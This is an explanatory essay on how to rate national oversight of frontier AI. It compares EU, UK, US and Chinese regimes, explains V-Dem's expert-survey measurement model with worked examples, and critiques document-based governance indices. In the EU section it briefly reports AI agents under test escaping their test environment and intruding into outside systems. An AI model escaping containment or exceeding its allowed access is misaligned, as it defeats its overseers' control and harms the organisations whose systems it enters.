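# Rating national oversight of frontier AI with expert judgments and measurement models

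## What is being rated, and two ways to rate it

Political scientists have long rated countries on qualities that can't be measured directly, such as how democratic a government is or how free its universities are. One of the best-known projects, Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), asks several experts to judge each country on described scales, then uses a statistical model to turn their answers into scores with a stated uncertainty. A similar method might be used to rate how well states oversee frontier AI. The obvious alternative is to score laws and other published documents by fixed rules, and the two methods could also be combined. The choice depends partly on how one defines oversight.

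Frontier AI means the most capable AI models of the day, but governments draw the boundary in different places. The Australian government refers to "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability" (Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI*, 2026). California's law covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026). The European Union has a category of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission links to large-scale harms such as biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) argues that developers'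 own criteria still partly settle what "frontier" means. If raters in Brussels and Sacramento have different models in mind, they are scoring different things, so a rating has to fix one boundary for every country.

Frontier AI oversight is what a state does, in law and in practice, to check and constrain frontier AI models and their developers. A regime is all of one jurisdiction's oversight arrangements at a given time. The EU counts as one jurisdiction although it is not a state, and the US regime includes the laws of California and New York as well as federal measures.

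A state can test models itself, require developers to disclose how they manage risk, order independent audits, investigate incidents, impose fines, and delay or stop a release. These powers constrain developers to very different degrees. A company can comply fully with a disclosure rule and still release the model it planned, on schedule. A regulator with the power to halt releases can prevent that if it is willing to act.

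### The example item

Survey researchers call a single question with fixed answers an item. One item will serve as the example from here on: "How far does a public body check frontier models before release in practice?" A rater chooses among four answers:

- 0: not at all
- 1: only when the developer agrees
- 2: required for some models
- 3: required for all, with power to delay release

Tests by a developer or by outside firms it hires do not count, because neither is a public body. Checks after release do not count either. A power that an agency holds but never uses should also not count, because of the words "in practice". The scale favors compulsory examination, so a public institute that carefully examines every frontier model, but only by invitation, stays at 1.

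### Law and practice in late 2026

The EU has the most developed powers on paper. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, placed them among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents from developers and evaluate their models. Under *Article 93* (European Commission), it may also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines run up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators can get every level of access open to the developer's employees, including access to the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work). The same regulation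 lets the Commission keep a model off the market in urgent cases before opening formal proceedings, based on a prima facie finding of infringement.

Under *Article 92* of the act, also on the European Commission's site, the AI Office "may" evaluate a model if the documents it has obtained are insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. The word "may" matters for the example item because the article does not oblige the Office to test each model before release.

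So far the Office has mostly asked questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates its first formal requests to 24 August 2026. The subject was urgent by then, because in July OpenAI agents under test had escaped their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic had found three intrusions by its own models. In September a Commission spokesman said that the AI Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore", according to the news agency AFP, as cited in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Yet Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a report on the Commission's requests to the two companies, noted that the Commission had neither found a breach nor imposed a sanction. In November the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told journalists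 that the Office was still analysing the companies' first answers and had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. She also admitted that Brussels had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

It is unclear whether the act applies to models before release. Some lawyers hold that it covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. This is hard to reconcile with a power to keep models off the market, and a rater would have to take a position on it.

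The British case is close to the reverse. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, found no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. Its list of ten gaps includes the lack of any statutory power to obtain access to models, any mandatory incident reporting and any power to restrict or halt deployment. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests models, "is not a regulator", and developers cooperate with it by choice. But cooperate they do. A minister, in an exchange that Westminster Brief reproduces, credited AISI with having engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, Anthropic's Mythos among them. ("Engaged with" could mean weeks of testing or a few meetings. The remark does not settle which.)

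The committee wants this to have a legal basis. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* describes the committee's proposal for a regulator, separate from AISI, that could delay or prohibit deployment. For now, the government relies on requests. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a statement from the start of December, the Prime Minister asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

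Britain's arrangement rests on consent, so it can change without any change in the law, and it nearly did. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported in October that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI before release, and had then reversed course. If the companies had complied, the correct British answer to the example item could have dropped from 1 to 0 because of a US decision.

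The United States has no binding federal law on frontier AI oversight. In *United States*, the lawyer Jonathan Tam describes a federal approach of voluntary measures, including a framework for government cybersecurity evaluations and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, alongside several bills that Congress has not passed. Anthropic has drafted another bill, which, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would let the government halt a model only by asking a federal judge, and only for a short list of extreme risks. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says he thinks the November elections made federal legislation more likely, though he expects a presidential veto to be hard to overcome.

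The states have gone further. California's law has been in force since January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, finds that all three states centre their laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. How much California's law constrains companies depends partly on how officials apply it, and two agencies could produce quite different oversight from the same text. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of the law's implementation, points to choices that officials still face: which companies to cover, how much detail to require in a safety framework, and how to sort incident reports.

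China is the other of the two countries whose developers build most of the leading models. Its interim measures on generative AI, adopted in 2023, require providers of public-facing services that could sway public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. An outsider cannot tell from the text alone how closely officials examine a frontier model, or for which dangers.

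### What a statute alone would show

Suppose a scorer had to answer the example item using only legislation. The United Kingdom would score 0, since no statute provides for any check. For the EU, the scorer would find powers to inspect models and to stop them, and might well choose 2 or 3. A stricter scorer would hesitate to go that high, because Article 92 says "may" and no model has to pass a check before release.

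Published accounts of practice suggest the opposite ratings. Britain looks like a 1. The steps Virkkunen described in the EU were requests for information, so the EU looks more like a 0, unless the AI Office has been quietly testing unreleased models. This is one item at one moment, and the EU's powers were only months old, so the order may not last. Still, rating practice from the law alone would have put the two in the wrong order.

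Reading documents more closely can close some of the gap. Schwab and colleagues coded individual provisions in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, recording both whether each provision existed and how binding it was. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Almost every evaluation body in the sample lacked the power to act on what it found. Close reading can therefore distinguish a strong law from a weak one, but the text of a law doesn't show whether anyone uses it.

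### Latent variables, experts and documents

The strength of a country's oversight is what statisticians call a latent variable, a quantity that nobody can observe directly and that has to be inferred from its signs. A teacher infers a pupil's skill at arithmetic in the same way, from answers to particular sums. The signs of oversight include the powers in a statute, the tests an agency carried out, the fines it imposed and the releases it held up.

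Expert coding is one way to collect the signs. Several people who know a country independently place it on a described scale like the one above. V-Dem typically gathers answers from five experts for each country and year. It explains that it is easy to see whether a legislature has the legal right to investigate the executive, but judging how far the legislature actually does so takes deep knowledge of the case. Almost the same reasoning applies to AI. An expert on British AI policy, for example, might know what "engaged with" meant in the case of Mythos. But experts can be wrong, overestimate what they know, and read the same scale differently.

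Document-based scoring assigns points by fixed rules to what laws, policies and other published records show. Its great advantage is that anyone can check the result against the source. The documents can include a minister's remark in a debate or a newspaper interview with a commissioner as well as statutes, and a scorer who is allowed to use such records gets much closer to practice. But records of practice are less complete than statute books, and they conflict. Punto Informatico described the AI Office's October requests as an investigation, while Virkkunen said a few weeks later that investigations were a step the Commission could still take. A scorer checking whether the regulator had opened an investigation would find a yes in one article and a no in the other.

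### Four possible designs

The source of the judgments and the method for turning them into a score are independent choices, though people tend to assume that expert ratings come with sophisticated statistics and document scores with simple addition. A rater, which can be a person or a language model, makes the judgments from knowledge or from documents. The score can then be a plain average or sum of those judgments, or it can come from a measurement model, which infers the latent variable from the ratings and quantifies the uncertainty of the estimate.

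| Source | Simple average or sum | Measurement model |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Average the experts' answers to each item | Estimate the latent variable from the answers, allowing for differences between experts (V-Dem's design) |
| Documents | Add up points for provisions and records | Treat each provision or record as a sign of the latent variable, and estimate how much it reveals |

If five experts answer the example item for one country with 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, the plain average counts every answer equally and gives 1.6. A measurement model also uses the same experts' answers about other countries. If the expert who answered 3 tends to choose higher categories than colleagues rating the same countries, the model attributes part of that 3 to habit and lowers the estimate. It also gives a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability if the model is right.

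The same contrast exists for documents. Suppose a scorer gives one point each for mandatory incident reporting, a legal right of access to models, a power to halt release, and a duty on a public body to test every model. The EU gets three points, missing only the last, and the United Kingdom gets none. Adding up the points gives incident reporting the same weight as the power to halt a release, which few people would defend. With enough regimes to compare, a measurement model can estimate the weights instead. If many regimes require incident reports, but only those with nearly everything else have the power to halt a release, having that power moves a regime further up the scale than requiring incident reports does.

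The better arithmetic cannot make up for the poorer source here. All four of those points concern what the law provides, so the latent variable behind them is the strength of the law on paper, however well the model estimates it. The data don't include AISI's voluntary tests, so the United Kingdom would stay at the bottom.

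## How the V-Dem model turns expert judgments into scores

One of V-Dem's questions is whether a country's citizens are free from political killings. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026) point out in *The V–Dem Measurement Model* that many states hide how far they rely on such killings. Nobody can therefore look the answer up in a statute or an official record. An expert who has followed the country for years will know of particular disappearances and can weigh them together. Other experts will know of other cases and weigh them differently, so V-Dem asks several.

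Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026) explain in *Methodology* that V-Dem staff take plain facts from existing sources, while experts judge how institutions work in practice. Where the project measures both law and practice, it bases its indices mainly on practice. A rating of frontier AI oversight could divide the work the same way, with research assistants recording what statutes allow and experts judging what agencies do.

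V-Dem seeks five experts for each country and question. At least three should be nationals or permanent residents of the country, and V-Dem excludes candidates with close ties to a party or to senior officials. The experts still disagree, and V-Dem argues that a plain average handles their disagreement badly because it doesn't correct for two differences between raters. Raters read the scale differently, so one person's "somewhat" is another's "mostly" (statisticians call this differential item functioning). They also differ in how much they know and how careful they are.

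### From a perception to an answer

The model starts from the assumption that each country has a true value on a continuous scale, and that each rater perceives this value with some error. For country $c$ at time $t$ and rater $r$,

$$\tilde{y}_{ctr} = z_{ct} + e_{ctr}$$

where $z$ is the true value, $\tilde{y}$ is the rater's perception and $e$ is the error. The errors average out to zero, and their typical size, $\sigma_r$, differs from rater to rater. An expert on British AI policy might have missed a test that AISI carried out, for example, or might have believed a rumor about one that never took place.

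Researchers see a rater's answer but not the perception behind it. Raters turn their perceptions into answers using thresholds, the points on the scale at which they move from one answer to the next. The example item has four possible answers, so each rater has three thresholds. A rater answers 2 ("required for some models") if their perception is above their second threshold and at or below their third.

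Thresholds differ between raters, so two raters who know the same facts and perceive the same level of oversight can give different scores. Suppose a law lets an agency demand models for testing, and the agency has used this power once. A lenient rater may decide that testing is now required for some models and answer 2. A stricter rater may answer 1 because they want to see the agency use the power regularly before giving a 2.

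Put together, these assumptions give the probability of each answer. If the answers are numbered from 0, the probability that rater $r$ gives answer $k$ is

$$\Pr(y_{ctr}=k) = \Phi(\gamma_{r,k+1} - \beta_r z_{ct}) - \Phi(\gamma_{r,k} - \beta_r z_{ct})$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below $x$. Reliability, $\beta_r$, equals $1/\sigma_r$, so a rater who makes small errors has a large $\beta$. Each $\gamma$ is one of the rater's thresholds divided by $\sigma_r$. The outermost thresholds are minus and plus infinity because the lowest and highest answers are open-ended.

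Take a country whose true value on the example item is 0.5, and two raters who both have $\beta = 1$. Rater A has thresholds at −1, 0 and 1. Rater B is stricter, with thresholds at −0.5, 0.7 and 1.8. The probability that A answers 2 is $\Phi(1-0.5) - \Phi(0-0.5)$, or 0.69 − 0.31 = 0.38. The other probabilities follow in the same way:

| Answer | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| 0: not at all | 0.07 | 0.16 |
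| 1: only when the developer agrees | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| 2: required for some models | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 3: required for all, with power to delay release | 0.31 | 0.10 |

A's most likely answer is 2 and B's is 1. A large panel of raters like A would give this country an average of 1.93, and a large panel of raters like B would give it 1.36. If raters like A score one country and raters like B score another with the same oversight, plain averages will put the first country more than half a category ahead.

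### Telling strictness from error

A single case can't show why two raters differ. If one answers 1 and the other 2, the first may be stricter or may have made a mistake. The pattern over several cases is more informative. Here are invented answers from three raters to the example item for the same five countries:

| Country | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
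| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

B ranks the countries in nearly the same order as A but rates four of the five one category lower. The model accounts for this by estimating higher thresholds for B, without reducing the weight of B's answers. C's answers have little relation to the others, so the model estimates a low $\beta$ for C. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the formula above gives nearly the same probabilities whatever the country's true value, so C's answers provide almost no information about the country.

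The model needs both reliabilities and personal thresholds. Marquardt and Pemstein (2018), in *IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data*, note that a model with only reliabilities treats a consistently strict rater as unreliable. Such a model would discard much of what B knows.

### What the model assumes in advance

Few experts rate enough countries to fill a table like the one above. An expert who knows only a country with no oversight will answer 0 every time, so their ratings don't show where they would draw the line between 2 and 3. The model makes up for missing information with priors, which are assumptions about likely values that it can update using the data.

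The prior for rater reliability is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, cut off at zero. The cutoff rules out raters who systematically give higher ratings to countries with lower true values. Pemstein and colleagues consider this reasonable because their experts know "which direction is up".

For thresholds, the prior has three levels. Each rater's thresholds cluster around the average for experts on the same country, and the country averages cluster around a world average:

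$$\gamma_{r,k} \sim N(\gamma^{c}_{k},\, 0.2), \qquad \gamma^{c}_{k} \sim N(\gamma^{\mu}_{k},\, 0.2), \qquad \gamma^{\mu}_{k} \sim N(0,\, 6)$$

Experts on the same country can differ only at the first level, but experts on different countries can also differ at the second, so scale differences in the model tend to be larger between countries than within them. Some evidence supports grouping raters by country. V-Dem tested whether sex, age, education, employment and other personal traits predict how experts rate. Coppedge and colleagues report that only country of origin did so consistently, and that domestic experts judged more harshly.

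V-Dem chose the value 0.2 by judgment, after experiments and long discussion. Its text calls the value a variance, but a comment in its printed code calls it a standard deviation. Thresholds could spread about twice as far if it is a variance. Setting the value to zero would mean assuming that all raters use the scale identically, as a plain average does. If it were very high, the model could attribute almost any difference between two countries to a difference between their experts.

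The prior for the true values is the most unusual. Most similar models assume that every case comes from a normal distribution centered on zero. V-Dem tried this and got odd results for countries with few links to the rest of the data. In 2013–2014, for the only time in recent years, all raters agreed that the Netherlands was free from political killings, yet the model's estimate for the country fell. The model had too little information to place the country on the common scale, so the estimate was pulled toward the middle.

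V-Dem now centers each country's prior on the average of its experts' answers, weighted by how confident each expert is. Experts state this confidence on a scale up to 100 with every rating. Suppose three raters answer the example item for one country with 2, 2 and 0, and give confidences of 90, 60 and 50. The weighted average is

$$\frac{90 \times 2 + 60 \times 2 + 50 \times 0}{200} = 1.5$$

The model then standardizes this by subtracting the average over all cases and dividing by their standard deviation. If those are 1.3 and 1.0, the country's prior mean is 0.2. The prior variance is always 1, so the prior is equally strong whether a country's raters all agree or differ widely.

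In effect, the model starts from the average that an ordinary expert survey would have reported and moves away from it where the data support a change. Where links to other countries are sparse, the data provide little support for a change, so the score stays close to the average the model was supposed to improve on. The model also uses the same answers twice, first in the prior and then as data. A confident but wrong rater can therefore shift the starting point, even if the model later gives that rater a low $\beta$.

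### Vignettes, bridge coders and one-year ratings

V-Dem has three ways to compare the standards of, say, British and Brazilian experts. Each has raters with different expertise judge the same cases.

An anchoring vignette is a short description of an invented case. It names no country and contains all the information needed, so any rater can judge it. For the example item, one might read: "A law lets a public agency demand any frontier model for testing before release. The agency has used this power once. It has tested four other models at the developers' invitation." A rater who answers 2 here has a lower second threshold than a rater who answers 1.

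This vignette is meant to fall on the border between 1 and 2, because a case everyone agrees on would show little about where people draw their lines. V-Dem also writes its vignettes to fall near the borders between answers. In the model they work like any other case, except that their prior means are spaced evenly from −1.5 to 1.5 according to the border each one targets. For an item with three thresholds, the means would be −1.5, 0 and 1.5.

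V-Dem first used vignettes in its 2015/2016 update, when it sent 116 of them, covering 31 questions, to 599 experts from 94 countries. Nearly all its expert-coded questions now have vignettes. Experts can choose whether to rate them, and those who do typically see vignettes for a random fifth of the questions in their surveys. After each update, V-Dem finds and rewrites vignettes that raters ordered inconsistently. In 2018 it replaced about 20 percent of the worst-performing vignettes.

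The method depends on raters understanding the text in the same way. If one rater takes "tested" to mean a full safety evaluation and another takes it to mean a brief trial, they are judging different cases, and the model will incorrectly treat their different readings as different standards.

A bridge coder is an expert who also rates a second country over many years. According to Coppedge and colleagues, V-Dem has between 600 and 700 bridge coders (the document gives both figures), who rate 2.5 countries on average. The project first asked them to choose countries with histories as different as possible from their main country's, because an expert who uses the whole scale reveals more thresholds. It now directs them to countries with few bridges to other countries.

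About 350 other experts have each rated several countries, 5.5 on average, for a single year, usually 2012. V-Dem calls this lateral coding. These experts often saw a country differently from the people who rated its whole series, so its score jumped in that year without a real change in the country. V-Dem now uses one-year ratings as it uses vignettes, to learn about raters' thresholds and reliability, and leaves them out of the country's own score.

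All these links help the model estimate thresholds for every expert on a country, including those who rated nothing else. If one British expert is stricter than the Brazilians on shared cases, the model also raises its threshold estimates for the other British experts a little, because it clusters thresholds by country. Even so, V-Dem says it lacks the data to make scores fully comparable across countries.

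### Merging unchanged years

V-Dem's online form lets an expert drag one answer across a long run of years. Many experts judge a whole period at once, and if they misjudge it, the same mistake appears in every year. Counting each year as a separate judgment would exaggerate the amount of evidence. For example, experts on several northern European countries gave the same high answers for every year since the war. A model that treated these answers as decades of independent agreement would estimate that the raters were remarkably reliable and produce credible intervals that were far too narrow.

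The model therefore merges any period in which no expert changes an answer into one observation. Pemstein and colleagues think this probably merges too much, since some experts may have considered each decade afresh, but they prefer intervals that are too wide to ones that are too narrow.

They also rejected the common practice of narrowing intervals by assuming that a country's value each year is close to its value the year before. When they tried this on political killings in Germany, the high scores after the war pulled up the estimates for the Holocaust years, although every rater had put those years in the lowest category. Oversight of frontier AI can change just as abruptly. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on a single day in August 2026, and a model that smoothed over time would spread that change across the years on either side.

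Merging would leave a rating of frontier AI oversight with very little data. An expert on democracy in one country typically rates more than a century, with wars, coups and reforms that make the answers vary. Most of the laws that govern frontier AI took effect in 2026 or will take effect later. An expert on one jurisdiction might supply two or three distinct observations, too few to estimate that expert's three thresholds and reliability. Most of the information about raters would have to come from vignettes and ratings of other jurisdictions.

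### A worked estimate

The last step combines the raters' perceptions into one score. Return to the country whose prior mean was 0.2, and suppose that its three raters' perceptions are 0.9, 0.4 and −1.0, with reliabilities of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5. (In reality the model has to infer all of these from the answers.)

How much weight each rater gets follows from the perception equation. A rater's error has variance $\sigma_r^2$, which equals $1/\beta_r^2$. When several normally distributed pieces of evidence bear on one quantity, the best estimate weights each by one over its variance. The weight of a rater is therefore $\beta_r^2$, and the weight of the prior, whose variance is 1, is 1. With $m$ for the prior mean,

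$$\text{estimate} = \frac{m + \sum_r \beta_r^2\, \tilde{y}_r}{1 + \sum_r \beta_r^2}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_r \beta_r^2}$$

| | Value | β | Weight | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.2 | | 1.00 | 0.200 |
| First rater | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.025 |
| Second rater | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.400 |
| Third rater | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.250 |
| Sum | | | 4.50 | 2.375 |

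The estimate is 2.375 divided by 4.5, or 0.53, and its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{4.5}$, or 0.47. The plain average of the three perceptions is 0.10.

The working paper prints $\beta$ in this formula where the perception equation requires $\beta^2$. The printed version would give an estimate of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.50. This looks like a mistake in the write-up that doesn't affect V-Dem's published scores, because the program code in the same paper works directly from the answer probabilities and never uses the formula.

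Most of the gap between 0.53 and 0.10 comes from the third rater, whose rating gets a third of the weight in the plain average and about 6 percent in the model. Without this rater, the average would rise from 0.10 to 0.65, while the model's estimate would rise only from 0.53 to 0.62. Giving the third rater so little weight helps if that rater is careless, but it makes the score worse if that rater is the only one who knows what the agency really does and the other two share a mistake.

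The standard deviation is large. A 68 percent credible interval runs from 0.06 to 1.00, and a 95 percent interval from −0.40 to 1.45, on a scale where the standard deviation across all cases is roughly 1. Suppose a second country has an estimate of 0.20 with the same standard deviation. It would rank below the first in a league table, but the probability that its oversight is really weaker is only about 0.69, because the difference between the two estimates is 0.33 and the standard deviation of that difference is 0.67. The estimates would have to be about 1.1 apart for that probability to reach 0.95.

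Adding raters reduces the standard deviation slowly. With five raters whose $\beta$ is 1, it is $1/\sqrt{6}$, or 0.41, and halving that would take 23 such raters in total. These figures are optimistic because they are calculated as if the perceptions and reliabilities were known.

### What comes out of the model

The thresholds, reliabilities and true values are all unknown, and the estimate of each depends on the others. V-Dem's program searches for combinations of values that fit the experts' answers and the priors. It records many of these combinations, called draws, with more likely ones appearing more often, and keeps 1,800 draws for each question. A country's score is the median of its draws, and their spread shows the uncertainty. Computing one question takes between a few hours and several days, and V-Dem has over 200 questions.

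An analyst can estimate the probability that one country scores above another by finding the share of draws in which it does. In the worked example, the first country would score higher in about 1,240 of the 1,800 draws. Pemstein and colleagues recommend this kind of calculation for judging whether a country has changed over time. They describe checking whether two intervals overlap as only a rule of thumb.

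A score of 0.53 means little to a reader, so V-Dem also translates scores back to the original answers, using the thresholds of a typical rater. If those are −1, 0 and 1, then 0.53 falls in the range for answer 2. Because the score is uncertain, the true value has a probability of about 0.71 of lying in that range, 0.16 of lying in the range for 3, and 0.13 of lying in the range for 1. Another version gives the average answer that typical raters would choose, which was 1.93 for a true value of 0.5 in the earlier example. This version is easy to plot, but a move from 1.0 to 1.5 may not necessarily represent the same change as a move from 1.5 to 2.0.

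The program also estimates each rater's reliability. V-Dem uses these estimates to check new data by comparing an expert's latest ratings with the ratings it would expect given the expert's record and the other experts' answers.

### Does it beat a plain average?

Nobody knows the true level of political killings in each country, so researchers cannot check V-Dem's scores against it directly. Marquardt and Pemstein instead started with the real data on political killings, in which 1,171 experts had rated 174 countries, and kept the record of who had rated which country and year. They treated the average answers as the true values, then generated artificial answers to see which method recovered those values best.

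The artificial raters could differ in their reliability and their thresholds. Their reliability was identical, moderately varied or highly varied. In the highly varied setting, about 18 percent of them rated backwards, giving higher answers when the true value was lower. Their thresholds were either identical or differed in one of three patterns: a constant shift per rater, independent differences at each threshold, or differences that leaned strict or lenient. Each pattern had a moderate and an extreme version. This made 21 settings, each run three times. The study compared six models of increasing complexity with the plain average, measuring the average squared distance between the estimates and the true values.

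When all raters were equally reliable and used the same thresholds, the models did about as well as the plain average. As the raters became more different, the models did increasingly better than the average. Estimating each rater's reliability made a large difference when reliability varied a lot. Estimating personal thresholds mattered mainly when raters used the scale in extremely different ways. The full model, which estimates both, was the safest choice overall. It did worse than a simpler version, with a single shift per rater, when raters differed by very large constant shifts. The authors think such shifts are unlikely in practice.

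The choice of method also mattered in the real data. Kendall's rank correlation between the plain average and the models that estimate reliability ranged from 0.72 to 0.82. Leaving ties aside, the two methods ordered roughly one in every seven to eleven pairs of cases differently. The real data cannot show which order was right.

One weakness of this test is that the artificial answers came from the same kind of process that the models assume, and a method usually does well on data that match its assumptions. Marquardt and Pemstein (2021), in *Estimating latent traits from expert surveys*, partly addressed this problem by generating answers under different assumptions. Some of their artificial raters used thresholds, while others stretched and shifted the whole scale linearly, as a rival model assumes. Marquardt and Pemstein also varied how the true values were distributed and whether raters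 differed a little or a lot in reliability and scale use.

The results were similar. When expert error was low, the plain average did as well as the better models. When it was high, models that cluster raters by country beat the average, and it made little difference whether they assumed thresholds or a linear stretch, although the threshold version's intervals more often contained the true value. Models without clustering did poorly under most assumptions, probably because there were too few ratings per person to estimate each rater separately. The median also did poorly under most assumptions, even though it limits the influence of an eccentric rater.

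Neither study tested raters who share a mistake. Apart from differences in how raters use the scale, the artificial errors in both studies are independent, so they tend to cancel out.

So the model gains little when raters are about equally reliable and read the scale in the same way. The choice of method also matters less when experts rate more of the same cases, but only if the raters are fairly alike. In one version of the 2018 study, every expert rated every year of each country they covered. With small scale differences and moderate variation in reliability, nearly all the methods performed similarly, including the plain average. As scale differences and variation in reliability grew, the models again beat the average by a wide margin. They also beat it when no expert rated more than one country, but in that case large differences in how experts read the scale left substantial errors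 in the models' scores.

Nobody knows yet how much experts on frontier AI oversight would differ in how they use the scale or in what they know. The example item gives some reason to expect smaller differences in scale use than in V-Dem's data, because "only when the developer agrees" leaves less room for interpretation than "somewhat respected". Differences in knowledge could be larger, since much of what AISI and the AI Office do with unreleased models never becomes public. In that case, most of the model's benefit would come from estimating each rater's reliability, which it can do only if the raters judge enough cases in common.

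## How indices score AI governance from documents

The best reason to score documents is that anyone can check the result against the source. A scorer who publishes the rules before looking at any country also can't change them later to favor one. If the scorer overlooked a law, the government can send in the text and ask for a correction. A minister who wants a higher score can look up which missing provision would earn it, but couldn't learn that from an expert panel's average of 1.6.

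Four recent projects have scored AI governance in many countries from documents. None was designed to rate frontier AI oversight alone, but anyone using documents to do that would probably start from similar scoring rules.

### Points for laws and programs

*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of the four, which covers 135 countries and jurisdictions. Researchers who know each country search for laws, policies and government programs in the original languages. They must submit a public source for every coding decision, and the project archives it. A country coordinator or regional supervisor then looks for gaps, a global reviewer assesses the coding and the evidence, and a central team searches for inconsistencies between countries. Reviewers can send a questionnaire back several times. The 2026 edition assessed 376 "frameworks" (laws,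 policies, strategies and guidelines) and 828 government initiatives.

Of the index's 17 policy indicators, Safety and Security comes closest to frontier AI oversight, although it concerns AI systems in general. A country can earn up to 22 points on it, 16 for frameworks and 6 for initiatives. Most of the framework points depend on the type of document. A binding international law, such as an EU regulation, earns 12 points, a guideline 7 and a draft 1. A framework can earn up to one more point for each of four features: applying across sectors, consulting stakeholders, providing for implementation, and covering the indicator's themes. A framework that exempts defense and security loses a tenth of its points. Each initiative earns 2 points, and at most three count.

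Two invented countries illustrate the calculation. Country A is bound by an international law that names an implementing body but does not provide for monitoring, and its government has started no initiatives. Country B has only a guideline, but its government runs three programs.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Type of document | 12 | 7 |
| Applies across sectors | 1 | 1 |
| Consultation | 1 | not scored for guidelines |
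| Provisions for implementation | 0.5 | not scored for guidelines |
| Themes covered | 1 | 1 |
| Framework total | 15.5 | 9 |
| After defense exemption | 13.95 | 9 (no exemption) |
| Initiatives | 0 | 6 |
| Total out of 22 | 13.95 | 15 |
| Score out of 100 | 63 | 68 |

B scores higher. The rule counts initiatives without grading them, so a series of public seminars could score as much as a laboratory that tests models. The ranking might still be right if B's programs test models and nobody in A applies the law.

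The rule still gives much more weight to written frameworks than to initiatives. A country with a perfect framework and no initiatives scores 73 out of 100, while a country with no framework can score at most 27, however good its initiatives are. An institute like AISI would presumably count as one initiative, worth 9 points.

The rule also has a flaw: it can discourage governments from publishing guidance that helps companies follow the law. When researchers record two frameworks for an indicator, the index averages their scores. If A published a guideline like B's to help companies follow its law, and the researchers recorded both the law and the guideline, A's score would fall from 63 to 52.

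The Safety and Security indicator carries only 3 percent of the total score, because it is one of four policy indicators in the Trust and Safety dimension, policy makes up 60 percent of each dimension, and the five dimensions have equal weight. Civil society engagement makes up 10 percent of each dimension and background conditions 30 percent. The weights of these three pillars come from an exercise for the first edition in which the project's own team divided 100 points among them. Two of the background measures come from V-Dem, so some expert judgments enter the index indirectly.

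Adeleke and colleagues tested how much the ranking depends on arithmetic choices by recalculating it in 47 ways, using different weights, scaling methods and ways of combining scores. Even among the linear versions, which stay closest to the official method, about a third of the countries moved more than ten places. The published rank intervals come from 13 of these versions, so they reflect only the uncertainty from these choices and would be just as narrow if a researcher had missed an important law. Unlike V-Dem, the project can't estimate rater error from independent answers, because its reviewers correct a first coding instead of producing a second one.

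### Averages and tick marks

*AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) rates 40 countries on 43 indicators. The team, based at research institutes in China, takes its data from existing databases, surveys and its own desk research. One indicator records whether a country has a comprehensive national law on AI. A law in force gets 100 points, a published draft or a law not yet in force gets 50, and a plan to legislate gets 0. EU law in force counts for member states, but US state laws, such as California's, do not count toward the US score.

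The law must concern AI in general, but its purpose can be either to govern AI or to develop it. A statute that only promoted the AI industry could therefore earn the same 100 points as one that let a regulator halt releases.

The team averages this indicator with two others on legislation, averages the result with six other dimensions to score the policy instruments pillar, and averages that pillar with three others to get the overall score. When a country's comprehensive law takes effect, its score on the indicator rises from 50 to 100, which adds about 0.6 points to its overall score (50 ÷ 3 ÷ 7 ÷ 4). The team also standardizes some dimensions, though apparently not this one.

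Another indicator gives 100 points for publishing a national AI strategy. All 40 countries have published one, so it no longer distinguishes between them.

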